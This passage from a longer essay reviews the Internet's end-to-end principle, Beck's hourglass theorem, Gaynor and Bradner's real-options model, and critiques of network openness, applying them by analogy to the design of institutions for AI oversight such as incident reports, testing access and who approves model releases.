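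The narrow and broad versions of the principle can lead to different conclusions about whether an operator should build a fast lane for telephone calls. The narrow version gives no reason to object, because the endpoints cannot remove a delay that arises inside the network. The broad version does, because the fast lane favours an existing use and may make the network more expensive or less predictable for a future one.

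The narrow and broad versions of the end-to-end principle also need different evidence. An engineer can test the narrow version by working out which errors the endpoints would have to check for anyway. The broad version is a judgement that unknown future uses are worth more than greater efficiency in known ones. The Web is a striking example in its favour, but we cannot tell from the history of one successful network how much of its success came from its minimal design.

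### The hourglass model

Engineers often picture the Internet as an hourglass. Many applications, such as email and the Web, are at the top, and many ways of moving data, such as Ethernet and Wi-Fi, are at the bottom. The narrow waist is the Internet Protocol (IP), the common layer that gives computers addresses and carries packets between them without guaranteeing delivery. As far as the historian Andrew Russell knows, the picture began as a drawing of a margarita glass at a standards committee meeting in 1979 (Russell, 2019, *Hourglass model question*, a post to an Internet history mailing list).

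The computer scientist Micah Beck wanted a more precise account of why a narrow waist helps. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, treats a layer as a specification, a formal list of what the layer guarantees. Specification S₁ is weaker than S₂ if everything that S₁ guarantees follows from S₂. For any specification S, Beck defines two sets:

- pre(S) contains the lower-level systems on which engineers could implement S.
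- post(S) contains the applications that engineers could build using S.

The hourglass theorem states that if S₁ is weaker than S₂, then

post(S₁) ⊆ post(S₂) and pre(S₁) ⊇ pre(S₂).

The weaker layer supports the same applications as the stronger one or fewer, and the same lower-level systems or more can support it. An application that works with the weaker guarantees will also work with the stronger ones, because the stronger ones include them. For the same reason, any system that can provide the stronger guarantees can provide the weaker ones.

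Suppose a basic service delivers most packets eventually, while a strict service delivers every packet, in order, within a tenth of a second. Any application that runs on the basic service will run on the strict one, which can also support applications that need guaranteed speed. But a geostationary satellite link can provide only the basic service, because the signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down.

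A weaker layer is therefore not always better, since a layer that guaranteed nothing could run on any system but would be useless. Beck's solution is for the designer to start with a set N of necessary applications and look for the weakest layer that supports all of them. A specification S is sufficient if it supports every application in N, so that N ⊆ post(S). It is "minimally sufficient" if no strictly weaker specification is also sufficient.

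Designers can sometimes weaken the common layer without losing any applications. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that changing a layer's strength can leave unchanged either the set of applications it supports or the set of networks that can provide it. If designers remove error checking, for example, more kinds of network can provide the layer, and the applications still work because the endpoints can check for errors themselves. This argument is separate from the one about correctness in the file-transfer example. Beck also points out that the endpoints' check may be imperfect. TCP, the standard Internet software for reliable delivery, checks data shortly before handing it to the application, so an error in that last step can go undetected. Saltzer and colleagues' program would catch the error because it reads the finished file back from the disk.

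The theorem leaves the hardest decision to the designer, who has to choose N. People have a strong incentive to get their own applications included, because the finished layer may not support those left out. The designer also needs some idea of the future, since N may omit an application that later becomes important.

The theorem also does not explain why the Internet has so many uses, as Beck acknowledges, because weakening a layer can only reduce the number of uses it supports. He suspects the answer is "orthogonality", which means providing a few distinct basic operations that people can combine in many ways. His other example is the operating system Unix. Earlier systems often let only privileged code start a new process (a running program). Unix let ordinary programs do this by simply copying the current process, and it put sensitive changes, such as changing a file's owner, into separate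 operations with their own restrictions. Programmers could then write their own command interpreters, and later adapted Unix-like systems to mobile devices. Letting ordinary programs start processes also meant that a program could overwhelm a computer by starting too many.

Putting security in the common layer, as designers may be tempted to do, can reduce the number of possible implementations. The Grid, a system for sharing computing resources among institutions, required every user and resource to have a certificate from an approved authority. A layer without this requirement would have had more possible implementations, though Beck says the effect on the Grid's adoption is open to debate. *Interoperable Convergence of Storage, Networking, and Computation* (2017) reports that deliberately designing a minimally sufficient layer has proved exceedingly difficult. The Internet may therefore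 be less useful as a guide to creating such a layer than as an example of what one can do.

### The priorities behind the design

The Internet's minimal design also reflected its sponsor's priorities. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explains that the main aim was to connect existing networks effectively. He then lists seven further goals in order of importance:

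1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
2. The Internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a new host takes little effort.
7. It is possible to account for the resources people use.

Accountability came last among the Internet's design goals. Clark used the word more narrowly than in "public accountability", to mean keeping track of who uses which resources. The US military was paying for the network, and in wartime it would care more about keeping communications running than about detailed accounts. Clark thought the designers of a commercial network would reverse these priorities. In 1988 the Internet still had few tools for measuring use.

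In a commentary added in 2013, Clark praised "architectural minimality", meaning specifying as little as possible while still allowing later engineers to meet the goals. He also found it odd that the 1988 paper never mentioned security, which came first in his list of requirements from around 2008. The design depended on hosts behaving properly and had few ways to control those that did not.

Clark noted that the Internet's design also didn't require anyone to report when its recovery mechanisms had come into use. These mechanisms were good enough to hide programming errors, so the only sign of a fault might be a slow connection. It was also unclear who would receive such reports, because the design included no body responsible for managing the network as a whole.

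### A common layer for oversight

The Internet suggests an analogy for AI oversight, in which a few shared elements support many kinds of investigation. The table gives three possibilities.

| Shared element | What everyone has in common | What others add |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent name for each released version of a model | Judgements about its risks |
| Report format | The date, the model's identifier if known, a short account and a contact | Details needed by doctors, banks or security specialists |
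| Right of access | Permission for approved outsiders to test models on sale | The choice of tests, and deeper access for particular dangers |

In BLOG@CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf, one of the Internet's designers and now at Google, apply the Internet's principles to AI products. They call for simple core infrastructure, with more of the intelligence at the edges. They also propose neutral registries for shared resources such as model identifiers, and an AI equivalent of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards. Beck replied in BLOG@CACM's *Minimal Sufficiency* that the end-to-end principle is too informal for this purpose, and recommended looking for the weakest common services that support the intended applications. He added that formal specifications often leave out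 practical concerns such as security. Both posts are about making AI systems work together, so applying their ideas to oversight goes beyond what they argue.

Designing a report format involves roughly the same trade-off that Beck describes. If every report must state how much computation a developer used to train the model, a hospital that sees a patient harmed by a chatbot may be unable to file one. A format with no place for a model's identifier lets the hospital report easily, but investigators may not notice that ten hospitals have had trouble with the same model. Testers' access to models involves a similar choice. Testers can learn more from a model's weights than from its answers alone, but fewer developers could hand over the weights safely.

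The narrow end-to-end argument also applies to AI oversight. An automatic receipt proves that a report has reached an agency, but not that anyone has acted on it. The ARPANET's confirmations likewise did not show that a computer had carried out a request. Even if a developer tests its model and a hospital tests its own software, the combined system may still give a patient the wrong dose. Someone has to check that system as a whole, and that person needs to know what the hospital uses it for.

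The analogy is weakest where the people at the endpoints have reasons not to cooperate. The people at both ends of a file transfer benefit from an accurate copy, but a developer may prefer to keep a failure secret. A shared format and an identifier do not oblige the developer to report the failure or give an agency the power to demand an explanation.

A minimal layer can also be hard to change once many people depend on it. In the mid-1970s the Internet's designers rejected variable-length addresses because they would have been hard for the routers of the time to process quickly. Clark later wrote that such addresses would have served the Internet's longevity much better. Replacing the original address system has been extremely slow. An identifier for AI models could cause the same problem if its designers assume that each model is a single product from one company, but investigators later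 need to trace modified copies or groups of models working together.

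## A real options model of the Internet's design

Mark Gaynor of Boston University and Scott Bradner, a Harvard engineer who helped run the Internet Engineering Task Force, built a model to put a value on the innovation that a simple network allows. The model, adapted from work on computer design by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School, compares the value of widespread experimentation with the savings from central control.

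### Baldwin and Clark on modularity

A modular product has parts that designers can change separately, as long as the parts follow shared rules for fitting together. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, call these "design rules". The manufacturer of a modular computer can test a new version of each part and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Gaynor and Bradner, in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, give the example of a risky new processor that turns out slower than its predecessor. The manufacturer can keep the old processor and still adopt an improved display and memory. If the computer is a single piece, the manufacturer has to accept or reject the whole redesign.

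Suppose a redesign changes a computer's value by a random amount that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. The right to reject a bad redesign is then worth about 4. If the computer instead has four equal and independent modules, each module's redesign has a standard deviation of 5. The right to reject each one is worth about 2, so the four rights together are worth about 8. In general, dividing a system into *j* such modules multiplies the total value of being able to reject bad redesigns by √*j*.

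This formula leaves out the cost of modularity. Engineers must define the connections, test each new module and check that it works with the others. Clark and Baldwin's full calculation therefore subtracts the costs of running experiments and creating the modular structure.

In *Using Real Options to Value Modularity in Standards*, Gaynor and Bradner also recommend starting with a simple standard and adding to it as users' needs become clearer. They contrast Internet email with X.400, a rival that had many more features from the start and that experts had expected to win. The first Internet mail specification was four pages long, and a later version ran to 51. X.400 belonged to the OSI family of standards, which, like the Internet's standards, was modular and let users build services at the endpoints. The comparison is therefore better evidence for starting small than for modularity.

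### The value of the best attempt

Gaynor and Bradner's main model concerns who can experiment. Email could run on a separate mail server for every user or on a single server for the whole world. Separate servers cost more overall, but they let two people change their software and try a new feature without asking anyone. With a single server, only the operator can make changes.

The model uses five quantities:

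- **V** is the average value of one attempt to provide a service.
- **MU**, or market uncertainty, is the standard deviation of that value. It is high when providers cannot predict what users will want.
- **n** is the number of attempts.
- **Q(n)** is the average distance between V and the best of *n* attempts, measured in standard deviations.
- **BTA**, the business and technical advantage of central control, is the extra cost of the decentralised service.

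Gaynor, Bradner and colleagues, in *The Real Options Approach to Standards for Building Network-based Services*, assume that a central operator makes only one attempt. If the central service costs C, its expected net value is

V − C.

The decentralised service costs C + BTA, but users can choose the best of *n* attempts. Its expected net value is

V + MU × Q(n) − C − BTA.

The decentralised service is therefore better when

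MU × Q(n) > BTA.

V and C cancel out, so the choice does not depend on how good the average attempt is. The table gives the gain from experimentation, MU × Q(n), for two levels of uncertainty, assuming the attempts are independent and normally distributed.

| Attempts | Q(n) | Gain if MU is 10 | Gain if MU is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
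| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 | 12.5 |

Suppose BTA is 20. If MU is 10, decentralisation breaks even at about 28 attempts, so ten are too few to justify it but a hundred are enough. If MU is 5, it takes almost 20,000 attempts to break even. Doubling the uncertainty doubles the gain, while each extra attempt adds less than the last. The first ten attempts add more than the next ninety, and Gaynor and colleagues likewise find that most of the benefit comes from relatively few experiments.

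The option here is the users' right to ignore failed attempts. Gaynor and Bradner's *A Real Options Framework to Value Network, Protocol, and Service Architecture* subtracts only the cost of the winning attempt. That may be reasonable for users if private investors pay for the failures, but a government that funded a hundred testing teams would have to pay for all of them. In the example with MU at 10, a hundred attempts beat central control by 5.1, an advantage that disappears if each of the 99 failures costs 0.06.

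### How learning favours central control

Gaynor and colleagues extend the model to several generations of a service. Providers learn from one another's successes and failures, so later attempts differ less in value and experimentation becomes less useful.

Whether decentralisation overtakes a central cost advantage depends on how quickly learning reduces MU. Suppose that ten providers make attempts in each generation and that MU starts at 10, so the first generation gains 15.4. If MU then falls to a half, a third, a quarter of its original level and so on, the total gain grows without limit and would overtake a one-off central cost advantage of 40 in the eighth generation. If MU instead halves each generation, the total gain never exceeds 30.8, so decentralisation never catches up.

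These totals count the extra cost of decentralisation only once. If central control saves 10 in every generation, decentralisation is still better in the first, when it gains 15.4. When MU halves, the gain in the next generation is only 7.7, and central control becomes the better choice. New technology can reverse this shift by making users' needs uncertain again, as happened when private telephone exchanges became computerised and could offer many new features.

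Gaynor and colleagues therefore favour standards that allow both arrangements. Their example is SIP, a standard for Internet telephone calls. Two devices can use it to set up a call directly, or providers can run it through central servers. A competing standard, H.248, required a central controller. Gaynor and Bradner later reported that SIP was winning, and attributed this to its flexibility while the market was uncertain.

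### The telephone and email cases

Gaynor and Bradner support the model with two case studies, the first of which is about office telephones. A company could buy a private branch exchange (PBX), a switch on its own premises, or rent Centrex, a service that did the same job from the telephone company's switching centre. A PBX could replace Centrex for internal calls, but its owner still needed a connection to the public network (Lee and Sloan, 1987, *Competition in the Local Exchange Telephone Service Market*).

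Gaynor and Bradner plot the number of Centrex lines from 1983 to 1988. Centrex unexpectedly recovered in the mid-1980s. The two argue that PBX makers had by then tried thousands of features and that customers broadly agreed on which ones they wanted. Telephone companies could therefore copy successful features, such as voicemail, and offer them centrally.

Sirbu, Greenwald and colleagues, in *Advances in Network Technology*, give a different explanation. AT&T, which then owned most local telephone companies, stopped improving Centrex in the late 1970s and used its prices to steer customers towards PBXs. In 1984 an antitrust settlement separated the local companies from AT&T and barred them from manufacturing equipment. Many of them now had more to gain from Centrex than from selling PBXs, so they pressed switch makers to improve it. In 1982, moving a Centrex number to another room could require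 a written order, take two weeks and cost up to $100, while a PBX manager could do it at once from a terminal. The local companies began to offer similar control in 1985. Sirbu and colleagues report that Centrex grew by 6.8 per cent a year from 1984 to 1989, starting from a higher base of 8.3 million lines.

The two explanations are compatible, because the local companies could copy PBX features only after someone had learned which ones customers liked. But the breakup of AT&T changed the companies' incentives while uncertainty was supposedly falling, so the recovery cannot show how much uncertainty mattered. Lee and Sloan also found evidence that Centrex revenue was eroding, so the number of lines may overstate the recovery.

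The second case is the move to web-based email. Early Internet users collected their mail with software on their own computers, while services such as Hotmail and Yahoo Mail handled everything centrally. Gaynor and Bradner chart the growth of web-based email from early 1995 to the third quarter of 1999. They attribute the shift to falling uncertainty, as email programs had begun to offer the same features and the underlying standards had become stable.

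However, their chart covers only web-based services, so it does not show whether these services were taking users from other kinds of email or growing along with the Internet. Web-based email also let people read their messages from any computer, which they might have wanted regardless of how settled the other features were.

Both cases fit the model, but they are weak tests of it because they come from the same history of the Internet and the telephone network that Gaynor and colleagues used to develop the theory. Neither case provides a separate numerical measure of MU, so neither can show that the switch happened when MU × Q(n) fell below BTA. A stronger test would be to measure uncertainty in several markets first and then predict which would centralise.

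Gaynor and Bradner describe the framework as "not yet ready as a quantitative guide" for technical designers. They think that careful accounting can establish BTA, but that analysts may only be able to rate MU as low, medium or high, for example by how accurately experts forecast a market or whether one design has become dominant. Baldwin had a similar difficulty. In *Design rules* (2023), a retrospective article, she recalls practitioners asking where they could find the standard deviation, a question with no good answer because most designs have no price history. *Valuing Modularity as a Real Option* later provided a more flexible way to do the calculation, but that method still requires data.

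### Who would choose among oversight methods?

Gaynor and Bradner's calculation for communication networks can also help with the choice between centralised and decentralised AI oversight. Each attempt would be a method for finding dangerous behaviour in AI models. V would be the average harm that a method averts, and MU would measure how much the methods differ in effectiveness. In a decentralised system, universities, hospitals and security firms would develop their own tests, perhaps through a shared right of access. In a centralised system, one agency would choose a test for everyone, which would save money and make results easier to compare.

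On this reading, people should try many methods against a new danger and settle on a standard test once they understand it. The tests could be tailored even if the right of access were general-purpose.

The model assumes that people can rank the attempts afterwards and recognise the best one. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) lists this among the conditions for this kind of option value. Someone who tries a new email program soon finds out whether it is any good. But an agency might use a poor test for biological weapons risk for years without discovering that it is poor, because such attacks are rare even without a good test. Developers know more than the agency about their own models, but they may prefer the most lenient test.

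A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the correlation between the chooser's ratings of the methods and their true value. Under the model's other assumptions, the gain from choice becomes

r × MU × Q(n).

With MU at 10, BTA at 20 and a hundred methods, *r* must be at least 0.8 for decentralisation to be worthwhile. If the chooser picks at random, the gain is zero but the disadvantage of decentralising remains. If developers consistently choose weak tests, *r* is negative, and giving them more choice makes the result worse.

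The best reply is that the methods can be compared before a disaster happens. Gaynor and Bradner allow a negotiating body, instead of individual buyers, to make the selection. Such a body could plant faults in a model and see which teams find them. It can also check some findings without ranking the methods. If one team gets a model to give instructions for a nerve agent, another team can repeat the test to confirm the result. Planted faults are less useful for unfamiliar dangers, since someone has to think of a fault before planting it, but investigators can still try to reproduce an unexpected finding.

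### When the weakest overseer matters

Users of a communication network can ignore a bad service and choose a better one. In oversight, one bad performer may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that a developer needs approval from only one of several bodies and can choose which. The weakest body then sets the standard, and the expected value of the decentralised system becomes

V − MU × Q(n) − C − BTA.

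More bodies and greater uncertainty now make the system worse. With ten bodies and MU at 10, the weakest is on average 15.4 below the mean. Central control is better even if it saves no money.

Access to dangerous models raises a similar problem. If a hundred testing teams each hold a copy of a model's weights, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63 per cent. Having one very skilled team does not prevent the others from leaking the weights.

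For detection, however, the best performer can matter most. If ten teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a danger, the chance that at least one notices it is about 97 per cent. If a central agency makes the only attempt and misses the danger, nobody else is looking for it.

Designers can therefore decentralise some tasks and centralise others. One secure facility could hold the weights while many teams design tests to run there. Any team could raise an alarm, but a single agency would decide whether to stop a release, so the developer could not choose the most lenient judge. The agency should also check alarms before acting on them. If each of ten teams independently objects to 5 per cent of safe models, at least one will object to about 40 per cent of them. Much would still depend on the agency, which may respond slowly or dismiss a correct warning.

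### Overseers with the same blind spots

The model's numbers also depend on the attempts being independent. AI testers may use the same benchmarks, read the same research and receive the same limited access from a developer. If so, a hundred teams may provide much less variety than a hundred independent teams would.

If every pair of attempts has the same correlation, *c*, the gain from experimentation is

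MU × Q(n) × √(1 − c).

With MU at 10 and a hundred attempts, a correlation of 0.5 between attempts reduces the gain from 25.1 to 17.7, which is less than a BTA of 20. At that BTA, decentralisation is no longer worthwhile once the correlation exceeds about 0.36.

Gaynor and Bradner acknowledge that the results of real attempts are probably correlated and probably not normally distributed, but argue that the best of many attempts is still at least as good, on average, as a single one. This is true, but it does not show that the improvement is large enough to justify the extra cost. They also suspect that extreme results are more common than a normal distribution implies, which would mean more outstanding successes and more spectacular failures. That would strengthen both the case for many independent searches for danger and the case against letting developers choose who approves their models.

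A more practical response is to make the overseers less alike. A funder could support ten teams with different kinds of expertise and access instead of a hundred that run similar tests. With MU at 10, ten independent teams would gain 15.4, slightly more than a hundred teams with a correlation of 0.65. The ten teams would probably also cost much less.

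## What the critics of the end-to-end principle found

By 2001 the Internet no longer matched the simple picture behind the end-to-end principle, because companies, network operators and governments had put equipment between the endpoints to inspect, change or block traffic. Some critics thought the design had relied on users who trusted one another. Others thought the principle's admirers had turned modest engineering advice into a ban on managing the network.

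### Endpoints that cannot trust each other

Marjory Blumenthal, a technology policy specialist, and David Clark, who had helped name the principle, made the first criticism in "Rethinking the Design of the Internet" (2001). Unlike the two computers in a file transfer, people on a public network may have opposing interests. A recipient may not want a message, and a buyer may doubt that the seller exists. A government may want to read or stop a message that the sender and recipient both want delivered.

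In *The Beginnings and Prospective Ending of "End-to-End"*, the economist Paul David (2001) lists three pressures that Blumenthal and Clark identified. Some users behaved badly, applications such as live video needed faster and steadier delivery, and large Internet providers were looking for new ways to compete.

Blumenthal and Clark also saw that many people would rather not manage everything at the endpoints. A household may own a computer, several phones and a television box, each with its own settings. If the owner has a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of making a mistake on each of six devices, the chance of at least one mistake is about 47 per cent. Letting one protective device or company manage the settings reduces that risk, but the household then depends on it.

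Clark and Blumenthal later partly answered their own criticism in *The end-to-end argument and application design*. They point out that the 1984 paper divided a system into only two parts, the communication network and everything else. A mail server is outside the network, but it isn't an ordinary endpoint. They therefore reinterpret the argument in terms of whether the people who depend on a function can trust whoever performs it. A spam filter run by a mail company the user chose passes this test, but a filter that a hostile government puts on the same route does not. Tim Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, also treats trust as an important criterion for deciding where to put a function.

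### The costs of an open network

David regards the Internet's openness as a public good. Anyone could connect a network cheaply and try a new application, and everyone else gained from the successful ones. He traces the Internet's lack of safeguards to its builders, who were researchers with similar habits, supervised in their use of the network by their universities and institutes. Identity and security were not problems for them, so they made few provisions for either.

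That supervision did not extend to the general public. The US National Science Foundation, which paid for the main academic network, began to admit commercial traffic around 1990 and retired the network in 1995 in favour of private ones. It did so quickly, with little discussion of how to regulate what followed. Users could now cause problems for strangers, for example by sending spam or flooding a website with traffic.

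Economists worried most about congestion, which they compared to overgrazing on common land. Internet software that uses TCP slows down when the network starts losing packets, but applications don't have to use TCP. Some streaming video didn't, so it could take capacity from applications that had slowed down. Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian proposed an auction in which every packet would carry a bid. When a link was full, it would carry only the packets with the highest bids, and their users would all pay the lowest accepted bid.

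The auction would have needed a very different network. Someone who downloads a large file sends only a short request, and the archive sends back thousands of packets. A router that charged the sender would have billed the archive for congestion that the user caused. To bill the right person, the network would have had to track and account for traffic in ways that its simple routers could not.

David replied that the feared chronic congestion had not appeared, because operators had expanded capacity as traffic grew. The worst delays tended to be at the points where providers' networks met, and seemed to result from how the providers supplied capacity there. Providers did not have to collect or publish figures on delays, so experts could not agree how much congestion there was.

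Before adding a technical remedy to the core of the network, David suggested asking whether the problem would persist without the remedy and whether the remedy would keep working. He expected engineers to overlook legal remedies, which can deter people even when detection is imperfect. If a firm would save $1 million by breaking a rule and has a one in ten chance of being caught, a fine above $10 million would remove the expected gain. David acknowledged that courts may struggle to impose such a fine if the firm, its customers and its equipment are in different countries.

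David mainly feared that a loss of openness would be hard to reverse. A large provider that built a private network for premium services would have little reason to dismantle it, and a rival wealthy enough to compete would have the same incentives. David also doubted that it was worth upgrading the Internet for live voice calls, since mobile phones and satellites could carry them. Internet calls became common anyway, mostly over ordinary connections that had become faster. He was wrong about which uses would matter, which supports his own argument for keeping the network open to other people's guesses.

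### What the original argument permits

Richard Bennett, a network engineer, objected to how campaigners used the principle in disputes over Internet regulation. His *Designed for Change* (2009) accepts that the Internet is appealing partly because almost anyone with an idea can write a program and offer it to the world. It rejects the belief that a design decision from the 1970s forbids operators from managing traffic, even when doing so would benefit their customers.

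Reed (2007), one of the principle's originators, described it in similarly narrow terms in a mailing-list post, *end to end arguments in systems design*. He recalled that the core problem was whether to put a function inside or outside the shared network. He said he was tired of the debate and compared the accumulated interpretations to a Talmud.

Bennett and Moors also found fault with the file-transfer example. In *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument*, Bennett repeats Moors's observation that the real endpoint is the file-transfer program. TCP is therefore an intermediate level, so putting error recovery there seems to contradict the argument. Noel Chiappa, who was in the same discussion, saw no inconsistency. The 1984 paper allows partial checks at lower levels, so TCP's check is consistent with it as long as the program also makes its own. Moors's objection applies to programmers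 who leave out the program's check.

Bennett is right that the original argument does not prohibit putting functions in the network. In some cases it even favours doing so. If an attacker takes over 10,000 computers, each can be made to send one megabit a second to a website whose connection carries only 1,000 megabits a second. The website's computer can recognise and discard every hostile packet that arrives, but most legitimate packets never get through the full connection, and only a network operator further upstream can fix that.

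Under the narrow reading, people who oppose a new central function, on the Internet or in AI oversight, have to show how it would burden other users, because calling it a breach of the end-to-end principle does not settle the argument. This reading does not refute the broad version's case for simple networks.

### Control that moves into devices

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, feared that a neutral network could lead to less freedom at its edges. His article "The Generative Internet" (2006) starts from the personal computer, which will run software from anyone. This openness let amateurs invent new uses but also let viruses spread. Zittrain argued that if network operators do nothing about viruses, frightened users will buy devices whose makers decide what software can run and can alter the devices remotely.

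Control then passes to the manufacturer, and to anyone who can give the manufacturer orders. In 2006 a court in Texas ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to switch off most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes, after a jury found that they infringed a patent. The order, which an appeals court suspended, was practical only because EchoStar could disable the recorders remotely.

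Zittrain proposed judging each security measure by how much it reduces people's ability to create new uses, wherever in the system it operates. By this standard, an Internet provider that temporarily disconnects an infected computer might do less harm than a general move to locked devices. Smartphones later complicated his argument, because their makers can refuse or remove applications, yet outside developers have written millions of them. A controlled device can therefore support a great deal of invention, though on its maker's terms.

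Something similar could happen in AI oversight, where a minimal public body may increase private control. If the body does little more than receive reports, somebody else still has to decide which researchers may test a model and which customers may use it. That will often be the developer or the cloud company that runs the model.

### Functions that moved into the network

A "middlebox" is a device between the endpoints that does more than forward packets. The most common kind is the address translator, which rewrites the address on each packet that passes through it. The Internet's original addressing system has room for about four billion addresses, and translators let many computers share one.

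Address translation was convenient locally but caused problems elsewhere. TCP's error check depends on addresses staying the same, so the translator has to correct for the change. Some applications also include addresses in their own messages, and they work properly only if the translator can interpret those messages. David mentions software licensing systems that identified customers by their addresses and would be likely to reject a legitimate customer behind a translator. The middle of the network now had to handle details of particular applications, which the original designers had tried to keep at the ends.

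Firewalls block unwanted connections at the edge of an organisation's network, and governments can use the same method. In 2001, relatively few links connected China to the rest of the Internet, so the authorities could filter the whole country's traffic there. They did not need users' consent, whereas a university's staff might know about its firewall and agree to it.

Email shows how long it can take to add identity to a system that began without it. The mail protocol of 1982 let a sender claim to be anyone. As spam increased, mail companies began filtering messages on their servers, and engineers developed ways for a server to prove that it was allowed to send mail for a domain, such as a company's web address. Google and Yahoo did not require such proof from bulk senders until February 2024. The proof identifies the domain but doesn't show that its owner is honest, since a spammer can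 register one.

Forged addresses on packets have been another persistent problem, because attackers use them to hide where a flood of traffic comes from. In 2000 Internet engineers published advice that providers should discard packets whose source address could not belong to the customer sending them. Some providers have never followed this advice, which requires them to pay for filtering that mostly benefits victims on other networks.

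### How middleboxes obstruct new protocols

Middleboxes also made the Internet harder to change, a process that engineers call ossification. A device that inspects traffic has to be built on assumptions about what normal traffic looks like, so it may damage or block traffic that uses a new protocol that both endpoints support.

Honda, Nishida and colleagues measured the problem in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (2011). Between September 2010 and April 2011, volunteers in 24 countries ran a program on 142 networks, including home connections, mobile networks and public hotspots. The program sent specially made TCP messages to the researchers' server, which returned a copy of what it had received. Any difference between the two showed that something on the way had altered the message.

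TCP's designers left space in its messages for optional fields so that features could be added later. In one test, the messages that open a connection included an optional field that no middlebox would recognise. The table shows how often that field disappeared. A port is a number that indicates which kind of service a message is for.

| Type of traffic | Paths tested | Paths that removed the new field |
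|---|---|---|
| Unassigned port | 135 | 6 (4%) |
| Ordinary web | 142 | 20 (14%) |
| Encrypted web | 142 | 9 (6%) |

Seven more networks blocked the unassigned port completely. Across all their tests, Honda and colleagues found that at least a quarter of paths interfered with TCP beyond basic firewalling. They concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, but only within tight limits. The equivalent fields in the Internet Protocol had been unusable for about twenty years because they forced routers to process packets more slowly.

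Multipath TCP, which lets a phone use Wi-Fi and a mobile connection together, had to work around these limits. The simplest design would number the data once and divide it between the two paths, so that one might carry pieces 1, 3 and 5 and the other 2, 4 and 6. But between 2 and 10 per cent of the tested paths did not let data through when the numbers had gaps, and about a quarter blocked acknowledgements of such data. The designers therefore numbered each path separately and added a second set of numbers to put the data back in order. If middleboxes remove the new fields, the connection returns to ordinary TCP.

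The percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole Internet, because many volunteers came from the engineering community and 41 of the 142 networks were in Japan. The results still show that the obstacles were common enough for designers to need a fallback.

Later experience suggests that middleboxes can interfere with a TCP extension even after the connection opens normally. Honda and colleagues found that any path that accepted the new field at the start of a connection also accepted new fields afterwards. But Christoph Paasch of Apple reported in *Lessons learned* that, with two other TCP extensions, some middleboxes let a connection open normally and then reordered its packets or falsely marked all of them as having met congestion.

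One response is to hide more of the protocol from middleboxes. QUIC, which began at Google and became an Internet standard in 2021, does much the same job as TCP but encrypts most of its control information as well as the user's data, so middleboxes cannot come to depend on those details. When Google changed a single bit in a still-readable part of QUIC in 2016, one brand of firewall let the first few packets through and then discarded the rest.

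Encryption does not prevent a network from blocking QUIC altogether, so applications still need an alternative. Kosek, Blöcher and colleagues (*MUST, SHOULD, DON'T CARE*, 2020) expected TCP to remain the fallback for at least ten years and noted that QUIC would not suit every use. Encryption also hides information that operators use to find faults. After a long argument, QUIC's designers included one optional readable bit that lets operators estimate the delay on a connection but reveals almost nothing else.

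### Tussle in cyberspace

Clark, John Wroclawski, Karen Sollins and Robert Braden thought that engineers should expect such struggles and plan for them. Their paper "Tussle in Cyberspace", first published in 2002, calls the continuing contest between parties who want different things from the same system a "tussle". For example, internet users want privacy while governments want surveillance, and record companies want to stop music fans from sharing files. No design can satisfy everyone, and if a design tries to settle the contest permanently, the losing side has a reason to break it.

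The paper recommends designing for choice. For example, an email user can pick a provider that filters heavily or one that hardly filters, and can leave if the provider performs badly. Different users can then get different outcomes without changing the mail protocol.

"Tussle in Cyberspace" also recommends separating functions where interests diverge, so that a fight over one does not damage another. Its example of failing to do this is Internet domain names. A name such as "apple.com" helps a computer find a machine, but it is also a valuable trademark, so legal disputes over brands spread to the system for locating machines. If engineers had used meaningless names for the machines and a separate directory for the brands, lawyers could have fought over the directory alone.

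Clark describes the limits of this approach in a later set of slides, *Human rights in the balance*. Architecture and standards "can shape tussle but cannot prevent it", and rigid designs "will be broken". A commentary by the Internet Governance Project uses Clark's later work to criticise the hope that a new Internet could "design away" the social problems of the old one. Designers influence where a conflict takes place and who starts with an advantage, but do not determine who wins.

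The advice is hard to follow because engineers must guess in advance where interests will diverge. The designers of domain names, for example, had no particular reason to think about trademarks. Choice also helps only if the right people have it. An AI developer who chooses a lenient inspector puts other people in danger, whereas the harm from a lenient spam filter falls mostly on the email user who chose it.

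### When the overseen company is an endpoint

In AI oversight, the endpoint that knows the most is often the developer, and others cannot simply trust it because it may lose money or customers if its model does badly on a test.

The table gives three possible ways to use an endpoint's knowledge without relying entirely on its honesty.

| Task | Who knows most | Why they might mislead | Possible safeguard |
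|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model | The developer | A bad result may delay its release | An outside body repeats a random sample of the tests |
| Noticing harm in use | A hospital, bank or user | They may fear blame or a lawsuit | They report directly to a public body, with some legal protection |
| Recording which version was running | The developer or cloud company | The record may show who was liable | The developer deposits a checksum of each version at release |

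Repeating a sample of a developer's tests can be fairly effective. If the developer has falsified five of 100 reported results, an outside body that repeats 20 of the tests at random has about a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one with a false result. With a heavy penalty, that may be enough to deter falsification. But the tests must be repeatable, and the method cannot reveal a dangerous ability the developer never tested for or an incident it never reported.

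Reports from users and hospitals help fill that gap, because the developer does not control them. The same reasoning supports protecting employees who report problems inside a company. Users, hospitals and employees often know less than the developer about the cause of a problem, but they can establish that something went wrong.

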